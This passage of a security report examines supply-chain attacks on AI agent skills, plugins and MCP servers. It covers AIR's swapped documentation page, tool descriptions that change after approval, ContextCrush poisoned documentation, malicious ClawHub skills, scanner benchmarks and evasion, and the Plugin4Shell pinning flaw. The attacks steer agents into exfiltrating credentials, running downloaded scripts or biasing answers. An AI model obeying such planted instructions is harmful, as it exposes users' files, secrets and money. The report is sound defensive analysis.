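According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR spread the skill by submitting it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, which made the skill look as popular as the repository. AIR then bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

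The skill contained instructions to set up Stitch by following the documentation at a web address that AIR owned, which at first led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by skills.sh, rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same method to read files or enter internal systems.

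Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found nothing in the skill's text that an honest author would not write. Its instructions were to treat the online documentation as authoritative because Stitch was new and still changing, to install the software if it was missing, and not to trouble the user with the technical details. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google. A careful human reviewer could have noticed this, but only by checking where Google publishes the documentation.

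Hoppe considers that users gave permission for the script when they installed the skill. That is true if the runtime lets the agent run programs without asking. In a more cautious mode, the agent would have had to ask first, although a marketer who had just requested a web page might well have said yes.

A hash of the installed files would not have detected the change, because those files stayed the same when AIR replaced the page. The reviewers had approved a link to a page whose contents its owner controlled. Snyk (2026), a security company, uses the term "unverifiable dependencies" for outside addresses that steer an agent while it runs. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill.

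Others have checked parts of AIR's account. Hoppe traced the submission, its review and the skill file on GitHub, where the file was still available in late September. The Hacker News accepts that the scanners judge only the submitted package and that the weakness is real. It also points out that three weeks earlier, Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) had reported getting malicious skills past several of the same scanners. At least some of Trail of Bits' methods hid the malicious content inside the submitted files, so although its tests show that the scanners are weak, not every test shows this particular weakness.

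Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, or that some of them belonged to corporate accounts. AIR counted agents by the email addresses its script sent back. If the count is accurate, it is stronger evidence than an install counter, because it shows the script ran. In September, AIR described the result more strongly, writing that it had "seized control of over 26,000 agents", although its script had only collected email addresses.

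The number of packages with the same weakness is hard to estimate. In its funding announcement, AIR (2026) said that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, relied on untrusted external sources of instructions. This is another of the company's own counts, and it depends heavily on what the company considers untrusted. Many honest packages link to documentation that someone else maintains. Those links are a risk if the page's owner turns malicious or loses control of the address, but they aren't evidence of a current problem.

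### Tool servers that change their descriptions

An MCP server sends its tool descriptions to the runtime each time the two connect. The person who approved the server may have read the descriptions or seen only the server's name. Either way, the server can send different descriptions the next time.

Suppose a company approves a server with a tool for searching support tickets. A month later, the server's operator adds an instruction to the tool's description to include the contents of a local settings file with every search. The tool's name is the same, and the policy still allows calls to it. If the model follows the instruction, the runtime treats the call as a permitted search with a longer input.

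If the server runs on someone else's machine, the company has no installed program to hash, only an address. If it runs locally, hashing the program detects changes to descriptions written into it, but not to any it fetches from elsewhere. A better check is to hash the descriptions themselves at approval and compare the hashes at every connection. That would detect the added sentence, but not a tool whose description stays the same while the program behind it starts doing something else.

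Tool results need separate attention because they are supposed to change. Help Net Security describes ContextCrush, a case in which a coding agent retrieves documentation from a poisoned library in Context7, a documentation service. Instructions hidden in the documentation tell the agent to read local files and post their contents where the attacker can collect them. This could happen without any change to the tool descriptions the operator approved.

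### Static skills and servers that always fetch the latest release

Noma argues in its white paper that skills are in one respect safer than MCP servers. A skill is usually a set of files that doesn't change until somebody updates it by hand. Some MCP servers are configured to fetch their latest release every time the agent loads them. An operator who approves such a server in effect approves any program its author later publishes under the same name.

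The difference affects how fast a harmful release spreads and how long it lasts. If an attacker publishes one in the morning and the author withdraws it in the evening, every agent that loads the server in between fetches it without anybody deciding to update. Agents that load the server the next day get a clean release, although the harmful one may already have stolen credentials from the machines it reached. With a static skill, only the people who install or update it that day are affected, but they keep the harmful version until somebody removes it. TechRadar reports that in the skills.sh campaign, removal from the registry left the installed copies in place. Fixes for honest mistakes also reach static skills slowly.

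Noma's distinction holds only for the skill's own files. The files in AIR's skill never changed, but the skill became harmful to everyone who had installed it as soon as AIR edited the web page. A skill that relies on a live page is in practice closer to a server that fetches its latest release, because somebody else can change what it does at any time.

### What an approval has to cover

An approval that records only a package's name stays valid after any of these changes. To detect them, the runtime would have to tie the approval to four things and check that each one still matches before use.

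| Covered by the approval | What the runtime records | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A hash of every installed file | An update, or files replaced after a takeover | Anything the package fetches while running |
| Tool descriptions | The text and input format of each tool | Reworded or added tools | New behaviour behind the same description |
| Remote dependencies | Each outside address and a hash of what it served | A replaced page or program | A page that shows the agent something different from what it shows the checker |
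| Permissions | What the package may read, run and contact | A version that needs more than the old one | Harm that the existing permissions allow |

Remote dependencies are the most awkward of the four because documentation often changes for good reasons, so a strict comparison would fail every few days. An author can avoid this by copying the necessary pages into the package, where the hash of the installed files covers them, but the copy will go out of date and each new one will need another review. A service that must be live, such as a search tool, has no fixed content to approve.

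Permissions matter most in those cases, because the runtime can enforce them without inspecting the remote text. If users had approved AIR's skill to write web pages but not to install software or run downloaded programs, the agent could still have read the replaced page's instructions, but the runtime would have refused to run the script. This works only if the approval lists specific permissions. If the operator has allowed every tool a server offers, the approval also covers any tool the server adds later.

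## Scanning packages before installation

A scanner examines a package before anyone installs it and reports whether it looks malicious. Registries scan the packages that authors upload, and operators can scan packages before approving them. Judging a scanner requires both its detection rate, which is the share of malicious packages it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless packages it flags. The detection rate alone is not enough, because a scanner that flags every package detects every attack.

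### Pattern rules

The simplest scanners compare a package's files with a list of suspicious patterns. A basic rule matches text, such as the location of a password file. More elaborate rules follow data through the code, for example from the line that reads a key to the line that sends it over the network. This is static analysis, which means the scanner doesn't run any of the package's code, and it takes a fraction of a second per skill.

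Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tried to find out where this method stops working. Their scanner has five stages. They measure the density of dangerous keywords, statistical signs of encoded data, data flows from a secret to the network, unusual combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between a skill's description and its code. A weighted sum gives the total:

*S* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.20*s*₂ + 0.30*s*₃ + 0.15*s*₄ + 0.10*s*₅ + bonus

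The data-flow stage has the largest weight because a complete path from a secret to the network is rare in benign code. The scanner adds 5 points if two independent stages flag the package and 10 points if three or more do. A total of at least 25 out of 100 counts as a detection.

The researchers built 266 malicious skills. They made 199 by inserting harmful content into real, harmless skills, wrote 50 from scratch, and added 17 for particular attacks such as social engineering. They didn't require each attack to run successfully before including it, so some may not work in practice. The scanner detected 62% of the malicious skills, but the rate varied widely by type.

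| Attack | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside server | 28 | 93% |
| Code concealed inside other data | 28 | 93% |
| Dangerous commands in plain text | 29 | 83% |
| Running a script from a remote server | 29 | 28% |
| Malicious instructions in prose | 12 | 42% |
| Destroying the user's files or permissions | 11 | 0% |

The last two rows rest on very few samples, but the reasons for the failures apply beyond those samples. Code that deletes a user's projects differs from code that cleans up temporary files only in the folder it targets, so a rule against deletion would flag a great many legitimate skills. Malicious prose may contain no code, and the scanner caught it only when the skill also included some.

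The researchers then scanned the instruction files of 138,133 public skills and flagged 1.75% of them. They inspected the highest-scoring ones by hand and found that most were legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous-looking code because of their purpose.

### A language model as the reader

A second kind of scanner asks a language model to judge whether a package is malicious. The model can understand instructions written in prose and compare what a skill does with its stated purpose. For instance, network access makes sense in a tool that deploys websites but is odd in one that formats documents. But text in the package can mislead the model, and legitimate skills can look malicious because many of them also install programs or ask for access tokens.

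*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners of both kinds on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model generated the other 3,214, because the real attacks were too similar to test a scanner properly. The researchers wanted to cover every combination of where the harm is located, which of 15 harmful behaviours it produces, and how it is inserted. Code can carry nine of the behaviours in four ways, instructions can carry all 15 in three ways, and a mixture of the two can carry nine in three ways, which makes 108 combinations.

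A generated skill entered the benchmark only after a coding agent had run it in an isolated container. Either the monitoring had to record an expected sign of the attack, such as a connection to a particular address, or a second language model had to find the behaviour in the record with a confidence of at least 0.7. Of the candidates with harmful code, 94.5% passed, and of those with harmful instructions, 75.8% did. An instruction that changes only what the agent says leaves no trace in the operating system, so the verdict depended on the second model. Such an instruction also counted as confirmed if the agent recognised and refused it, so some of the "runtime-verified" skills contain an attack that failed.

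Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations, including these six.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| Cisco, without a model | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
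| Sentry, full version | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 |

The scanners with a language model found far more of the attacks than the others, but also raised far more false alarms. VirusTotal's four false alarms probably understate how often it flags harmless skills, because the harmless skills in the test were popular ones that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

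Most scanners detected harmful instructions less often than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell from 99% for code to 75% for instructions, and the rate for Cisco's rules fell from 47% to 19%. Sentry's scanner still detected 97.6% of the harmful instructions, so the detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that even the strongest scanner collapses on such attacks. However, Sentry's scanner also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills. The other model-based scanners had the most trouble with skills that make an agent put biased or false content into its answers. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model each found only about a third of these. Harmless skills also tell the agent what to write, so the scanner has to judge whether the instruction serves the advertised task.

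Counting only the 703 real attacks raises VirusTotal's detection rate from 21.6% to 87.9%. Most of these skills deliver an ordinary malicious program, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials in other ways. Two accounts published 81% of these skills, so a test that uses only past attacks may mostly measure how well a scanner recognises the work of two publishers.

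Guo and colleagues also tried 11 older tools, some made for malicious software libraries and others for hostile prompts. Each missed most of the malicious skills or flagged a large share of the harmless ones, and one flagged all 4,000. Combining two tools didn't help much. If an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, false alarms accumulated, and if both had to flag it, they usually missed most attacks. Neither sort of tool checks whether a skill's task justifies what its code and instructions do.

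### Program analysis combined with a model

Some malicious skills can be detected only by reading their files together, because no single file looks wrong. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a credential-stealing skill presented as a tool for diagnosing remote-access problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, which is a normal request. A configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it to a server.

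Their scanner, MalSkills, works in three stages. It first lists every sensitive operation in the package, such as reading a file, running a command or sending data. Rule-based program analysis finds these in code and configuration files. A language model looks for operations that the rules don't cover or that appear only in prose, and must report evidence with line numbers rather than a verdict. Second, MalSkills connects the operations in a graph by tracing which data passes from one to another. The model fills gaps here too, for example by matching "API key" in the instructions to a variable called "token" in the code. Third, the scanner searches the graph for known harmful patterns, and the model evaluates the result in context. In the example, the graph has a path from the credentials file to the upload.

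On 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills detected 92 attacks and raised five false alarms. Cisco's scanner, using the same language model, detected 93 but raised 22 false alarms. Wang and colleagues then removed one component of MalSkills at a time. Removing the rules that list operations cut detections from 92 to 27, and removing the model's final judgment raised false alarms from five to 49. Removing either of the other two components made almost no difference, so on this test most of the benefit came from using rules to collect evidence and a model to interpret it. Detection also depended on the choice of model, ranging from 70 to 95 attacks with four others.

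*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way so that a small model on the operator's own computer can do the judging. This suits companies that don't want to send private code to an outside service. The model first works out what abilities the skill's stated purpose would require, and later compares them with the evidence the rules have collected. Without the first step, the detection rate on one benchmark fell from 96% to 29%. The complete scanner takes 19 to 29 seconds per skill. It detected 87% of the attacks in MalSkillBench but only 74% of the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed, with a false-positive rate of about 5% on both. Many of the skills it missed did something sensitive that was consistent with their stated purpose.

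### Running the package in a sandbox

All these scanners judge a package by how its files look before use. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what they do, and most of the altered skills got past most of the scanners tested. They did not test MalSkills or SkillLite, so it is unknown how well those two would detect the altered skills.

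The researchers propose SkillDetonate, which runs the skill with a real agent in an isolated container and monitors its requests to the operating system. An attacker can disguise a credential-stealing skill in many ways, but the skill still has to read a credential and send it somewhere.

When the agent or a script opens a sensitive file outside the skill's own folder, the sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the real secret. SkillDetonate then tracks the marker. If a program reads it and writes another file, SkillDetonate treats that file as tainted, even if the program has encrypted the contents. If the marker appears in something the agent writes, the agent must have got it from the sensitive file. To observe the later stages of an attack, SkillDetonate also gives the agent any new instructions that a skill creates while running.

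The verdict depends on two policies, not on the agent's own opinion of the skill. Under the confidentiality policy, marked data must not reach a network address that isn't on an approved list. Under the integrity policy, the skill may write only to approved folders and may not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

SkillDetonate detected about 97% of synthetic attacks, averaged over the original skills and two altered versions of each. It also detected 89% of skills altered by a method that the researchers hadn't designed it against. It detected an average of 87% of real malicious skills, and this rate changed little when the researchers altered the skills' appearance. Cisco's scanner detected 99% of the same real skills unaltered, but about 10% of the altered versions.

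The 87% detection rate covers only the 622 of MalSkillBench's 703 real skills whose harm the researchers could reproduce in a single Linux container. If SkillDetonate missed all of the other 81, its rate would be about 77%. This limitation matters to operators whose developers use Macs, since much of the known malware targets Macs.

The 2% false-positive rate is even less certain. It comes from three false alarms among 150 harmless samples, all from the synthetic benchmark. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to nearly 6%, and nobody has measured it on ordinary skills from a registry.

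In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. The same skill might succeed with another agent, or with the same agent on another day. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, an attacker can also write instructions that steer the agent away from the harmful part during the test. Other attacks depend on conditions that the sandbox doesn't meet.

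*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) describes a scanner that deals with part of this problem by counting attempts as evidence. Its sandbox blocks dangerous actions and records what the agent declined to do and why. If an agent says it refused to send credentials, and the researchers can trace the request to the skill's own files, the request is evidence of what the skill's author intended, though it doesn't show that the skill sent any credentials. The scanner combines this record with pattern rules and a language model. It detected 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a model also detected 68, but it flagged 40 of the harmless skills. Adding the sandbox evidence improved the results more than adding the rules did. The researchers caution that a clean run doesn't prove a skill harmless.

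*SkillSentry* (2026) describes another system that runs skills. It detected 96% of the malicious skills in one benchmark with under 5% false positives, while Cisco's scanner with a model detected 97% with 54% false positives. Like most figures for new scanners, these come from the new system's developers.

### One scanner with very different scores

The choice of test can matter more than the choice of scanner. Several teams have tested Cisco's scanner without its language model, and their results differ widely. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports the lowest score, from a test on skills from held-out sources.

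| Tested by | Malicious skills | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 in a test set | 91% | 55% |
| Ou and colleagues | 2,863 in SkillTrustBench | 71% | 14% |
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 in MalSkillBench | 36% | 10% |
| Ou and colleagues | The same 3,944 | 26% | 12% |
| Ou and colleagues | 157 confirmed by Liu and colleagues | 7% | 4% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Set-aside sources | 2.5% | 1% |

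Detection rates vary partly because teams choose different settings. A scanner may raise several alerts about one skill, and each team decides how many alerts, or how serious an alert, should count as a detection. But settings can't explain all of the variation, because Ou and colleagues got detection rates of 71% and 7% from the same scanner on different collections. A buyer should ask which skills a vendor used to measure an advertised detection rate, and how many harmless skills the scanner flagged at the same setting.

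### What got through on ClawHub

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 looked at the registry between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available for download.

Two of them posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for market traders, and led to malware that steals data from Macs. Surprisingly, they used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, even though hundreds of examples had been published by then. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill delivered Mac malware inside an unusually large file, and many scanners skip files above a certain size. Another security company had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

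The other two skills contained nothing an antivirus engine would recognise. One offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to always use the links provided, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The other skill got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

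OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many the screening had blocked, so the rate at which the screening failed is unknown. Wang and colleagues used MalSkills to scan 150,108 skills from seven registries and manually confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of these, 230 came from ClawHub, which was already using VirusTotal. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings when the paper appeared.

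### How many alarms are true

A registry that receives an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the package is really malicious. This depends on the scanner and also on how common malicious packages are. If *p* is the share of packages that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

*share of alarms that are true* = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The following example, calculated for this report, applies SkillDetonate's figures of 87% detection and 2% false positives to 100,000 packages. The two values of *p* are the 0.16% that Liu and colleagues found in a broad collection of public skills and the 12% that Koi found on ClawHub during ClawHavoc.

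| | 0.16% malicious | 12% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 160 | 12,000 |
| Detected | 139 | 10,440 |
| Missed | 21 | 1,560 |
| Harmless packages flagged | 1,997 | 1,760 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6.5% | 86% |

An alarm from the same scanner is probably wrong in a quiet month but probably right during an attack like ClawHavoc. If a registry automatically blocked every flagged package in a quiet month, it would remove about 2,000 harmless packages to stop 139 malicious ones. Package authors would complain, and the registry would probably make the scanner less strict or start ignoring it. Automatic blocking is much easier to justify during an attack, although it would still remove 1,760 harmless packages.

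Wang and colleagues' scan shows a similar difference in practice. On ClawHub, where they confirmed about 0.6% of the skills as malicious, 230 of 252 alarms (91%) were correct. In the other six registries, where they confirmed about 0.13% as malicious, 170 of 368 alarms (46%) were correct. The registries also differ in other ways, so the base rate may not fully explain the difference.

These results are also better than the example predicts. Across all seven registries, false alarms made up only 0.15% of the skills scanned, although MalSkills had flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its benchmark. This is probably because benchmarks use popular skills with many functions, while an ordinary registry contains many short, simple ones. Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.15% raises the share of true alarms in the quiet month from 6.5% to 48%. Human reviewers could work through that list,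 but about half the alarms would still be false, which is too many to justify blocking skills without review.

Unlike a registry, an operator handles few enough packages to block every one that raises an alarm. At a false alarm rate of 2%, a company that wants to install 50 harmless packages can expect one false alarm. It can have someone look at that package or choose another.

### Where scanning helps

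Rule-based scanning is so fast that there is little reason to skip it. The SkillsMetric scanner processes 142 skills per second, so it can check 100,000 in about 12 minutes. SkillDetonate takes about two and a half minutes per skill, or 177 days of machine time for the same number. However, a registry can spread the work over many machines, and new uploads arrive gradually.

Simple scanning also works well against the attacks that have done most of the known damage. Large campaigns reuse the same text, programs and servers across hundreds of skills, so a single rule can remove most of those skills. Attackers can rewrite them, but that takes time, and the TradingView skills suggest that some attackers don't do it until scanning makes it necessary.

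Chen, Ji and colleagues recommend using the fast scanner as a filter and sending only suspicious packages to a slower one, which they estimate would cut the cost of review by a factor of about 50. But packages the first scanner misses never reach the second. In the researchers' own test, the skills that destroyed users' files triggered none of the five stages, so they would have skipped the second review. A registry could reduce this problem by also sending the sandbox a random sample of unflagged packages and every package that requests broad permissions.

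Scans before installation cannot detect some attacks, such as those that activate on a codeword or rely on a web page that changes later. Only monitoring during use could detect them. The financial advice skill is also hard to flag, because recommending a product through a commission link is legal and common. Whether it is fraud depends on what the publisher told the user and which products were on the list that day, and a scanner cannot determine either from the package alone.

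## Pinning, signing and provenance

A scanner's verdict applies only to the files it examined. To rely on that verdict later, an operator has to know that the runtime is loading the same files, and it helps to know who published them. Pinning, signing and provenance checks can establish these things, but they don't examine what a package does, so a malicious package can pass all of them.

### What each check proves

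Suppose a company has reviewed a plugin that searches support tickets and wants its agents to load exactly that version. It can start by recording a content hash of the plugin's files, which the runtime checks before loading them. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, so an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a different file with the same hash, far more than any computer could make. The company has to keep the recorded hash where an attacker can't change it. If a website hosts both a file and its hash, anyone who takes over the website can replace both.

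Git, the version-control system most plugin authors use, stores a project as a series of commits, which are snapshots of all the project's files. It identifies each commit by a hash, usually 40 characters long, of the commit's contents and history. A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the hash of the commit its reviewers approved.

The ticket plugin probably uses software libraries, which in turn use other libraries, and a pin on the plugin alone may leave their versions open. A lock file closes this gap by listing every direct and indirect dependency with an exact version and a hash, but only if the software that installs the dependencies uses it. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server on a workstation at Corelight, a network security company. The configuration named the same release throughout, yet the server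 ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. The server's developers had published a lock file with hashes, but the program that launched the server ignored it and looked up the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including its cryptography library.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or rebuild. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, but many users presumably follow the recommended setup.

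To sign packages digitally, a publisher keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. A signing program produces the signature from the private key and the package's hash, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed those exact files.

A signature proves little if other people can get the signing key. Kudelski Security describes an extreme case from October 2026 involving eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates browsers and other programs use to recognise genuine websites. Eight of its own certificates had private keys so weak that anyone could calculate them from public information and then issue false certificates. eMudhra revoked all eight the day after Mozilla received the report, but many programs don't check for revoked certificates and stay exposed until someone updates them.

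Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, reduces the risk of stolen keys by making them short-lived. The package author logs in with an existing account, such as GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this account to a newly created key for about ten minutes, long enough to sign the package and discard the key. An automated build service can sign in the same way under its own identity. An attacker can't steal the key after it is discarded, but can obtain a new one by getting into the account.

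An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody made or handled a file. The in-toto project defines a common format with two main parts. The subject lists the files by hash, and the predicate contains the claims about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a predicate about a build should say, including which service built the package, from which source and with which settings. It also grades how hard the statement is to forge:

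1. At Build Level 1, a statement exists, but the author may have written it.
2. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it.
3. At Build Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the steps that the author controls.

In-toto can cover more than the build. A project's owner can sign a list of the steps every release must go through and name who may carry out each one. A verifier then checks that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. The company with the ticket plugin could use this to require a signed statement from its own security reviewer. For skills, such a statement may be more useful than a build attestation, because a folder of written instructions often has no build to describe.

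Sigstore also records signatures in Rekor, a public append-only log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which each hash covers the two hashes below it, so the top hash covers the whole log. To prove that a log of *n* entries contains a particular signature, the log's operator supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. The verifier combines these hashes with the hash of the entry and checks that the result equals the published top hash. An author who watches the log can discover a signature that somebody else made in the author's name, but if nobody watches, the log only helps investigators afterwards.

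| Check | What is verified | Attacker it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The files match a recorded version | Someone who replaces files after the review | Whether the recorded version was safe, and who made it |
| Lock file | Every listed dependency matches too | Someone who publishes a harmful release of a library | Harm already in the locked versions, and anything fetched during use |
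| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed the files | Someone who alters the package on a registry's server | Dishonest signers, stolen keys and accounts, and old signed versions |
| Build attestation | A certain service built the package from certain source code | Someone who uploads a package built elsewhere | Malicious source code, or a compromised build service |
| Public log | The signature is on a record that others can inspect | Someone who tries to misuse an identity in secret | Any misuse that nobody looks for |

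A signature or attestation check also needs an expected signer or source repository. Plugins under ClawHub's squatted scopes would have passed a check that accepted any valid signature, because the unrelated accounts that published them could have signed them. The operator has to require an OpenClaw package to be signed by a particular OpenClaw account or built from a particular repository.

### What registries and plugin formats require

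Common plugin formats require very little pinning, signing or provenance. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere (the maker of the coding tool Cursor) published a shared format, Agent Plugins 1.0, on 6 August 2026. GitHub's *CLI plugin reference* lists the format's manifest fields, of which only the name and the format version are mandatory. The author and source repository are optional text that the plugin's author fills in, and there is no standard field for a hash, a signature or an attestation. A manifest may include extra data for a particular client, so a vendor could add signatures there, but other clients would ignore them.

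A marketplace can add a pin of its own. In the catalogues that GitHub's Copilot CLI reads, each plugin entry must have a name and a source, but the full commit hash that pins the plugin is optional. The CLI's reference documentation recommends including the hash for installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which let a repository's owner change what an existing name refers to.

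When the official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025, it required publishers to prove control of the GitHub account or internet domain that appears in the server's name. This makes impersonation harder but doesn't show that the program is safe. ClawHub originally required a GitHub account at least a week old, which established even less about who was publishing. The MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers, while most of the programs themselves are on general software registries such as npm and PyPI. npm introduced optional build attestations for publishers in 2023, and PyPI did so in 2024.

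None of these checks covers the tool descriptions that an MCP server sends at each connection. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that a tool's provider sign the description together with a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client verifies the signature and stores the version that the user approved. If the description or the permissions change, the provider has to issue a new version, and the client asks the user for approval again. Signatures also make it harder for a server to pass off its tool as another company's.

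Hashing the descriptions needs no cooperation from the server. Signing them works only if the provider takes part, which the November 2025 version of the protocol did not require. Neither a hash nor a signature can reveal new behaviour behind an unchanged description.

### Plugin4Shell

A commit hash protects a plugin only if the runtime compares the hash with what it downloaded. In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four widely used coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) didn't make this comparison, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell.

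To install a pinned plugin, an agent reads the approved commit's hash in the marketplace's catalogue and asks Git for that commit's files. AIR found that the agents then loaded whatever files Git had put in the folder. This is unsafe because Git also accepts branch names, and a branch (a named line of development within a repository) can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. Git could choose the branch when given such a name. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent receive different code, while the agent reported that it had installed the approved commit.

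The attacker doesn't have to break the hash function. The agents used the hash only as a name for looking something up, and never as a value to check. The repair is to ask Git which commit the files in the folder actually belong to, and to stop unless

*hash of the commit obtained* = *hash of the commit pinned*

This comparison takes about one line of code. It would also have caught a variant of the flaw in Gemini CLI, which fetched the correct commit but then referred to it by a temporary label that the repository's owner could also use as a branch name.

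The attacker has to control the repository, as the plugin's author, through a stolen account, or after a repository takeover. Pinning is supposed to protect users in these situations. The attack works even if the marketplace and its reviewers make no mistakes, because the reviewers see the harmless commit and the catalogue contains its correct hash.

Automatic updates extended the flaw to plugins already installed. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and repeat the faulty step each time. When a marketplace approves a new version and changes the pin, the agent may therefore fetch the attacker's code without the user doing anything, which is why AIR calls the attack "zero-click". The attack depends on a pin change, but the plugin's owner can prompt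 one by submitting a harmless update for review.

Copilot's default settings are more restrictive, according to GitHub's current reference. Plugins from the built-in marketplace update when a session starts, but those from other marketplaces do so only if the user or an administrator has turned on automatic updates. A project's settings file can't turn them on. Users of other marketplaces would then be exposed mainly when they install or update a plugin themselves.

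The main variant also depends on where the repository is hosted. GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline therefore refers to how many people use the four products, not how many had a plugin from a repository where the attack was possible. AIR built working exploits against all four agents, so there is little doubt that the flaw was real. Its commercial interest gives more reason to doubt its estimate of the scale than the flaw itself. In its announcement, AIR also claims that customers of its own marketplace product were safe.

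A marketplace could block the main variant by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub. But AIR points out that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't affect the Gemini CLI variant. More fundamentally, Git interprets the pin on the user's machine, after the marketplace's role is over. Only the agent can check which files it is about to load, so it has to make the comparison.

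### How the vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Anthropic was the first to fix it, in Claude Code 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day. The public release notes don't mention it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.146.0 and openly described the change as "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". AIR verified that fix on 12 August.

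Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the flaw in Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product, so existing copies stay vulnerable. It directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity, which according to Help Net Security doesn't have the pinning system that the attack exploits. That removes this flaw, but unless Antigravity has another way to hold a plugin at a reviewed version, users also lose the protection pinning was meant to provide.

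Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings on 17 September, and Copilot's change log still listed none on 27 September. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub responded that it bans branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. AIR's researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts.

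GitHub's own documentation supports the researchers, stating that Copilot CLI accepts any Git address and that the optional pin works for those addresses as well as GitHub repositories. On 23 October it still described pinned installs as immune to branch changes, with no exception for other hosts. GitHub's answer is sound for plugins on its own platform, which may well be most of them. For other plugins, Copilot users depend on a rule that the host may not have. An operator who can't confirm that a fix is in place can restrict Copilot to marketplaces whose plugins are all on GitHub.

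According to The Hacker News, no vendor had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. Many companies decide what to update using tools that search for these numbers, and those tools would not have flagged an old copy of Claude Code or Codex.

### Correctly signed and still malicious

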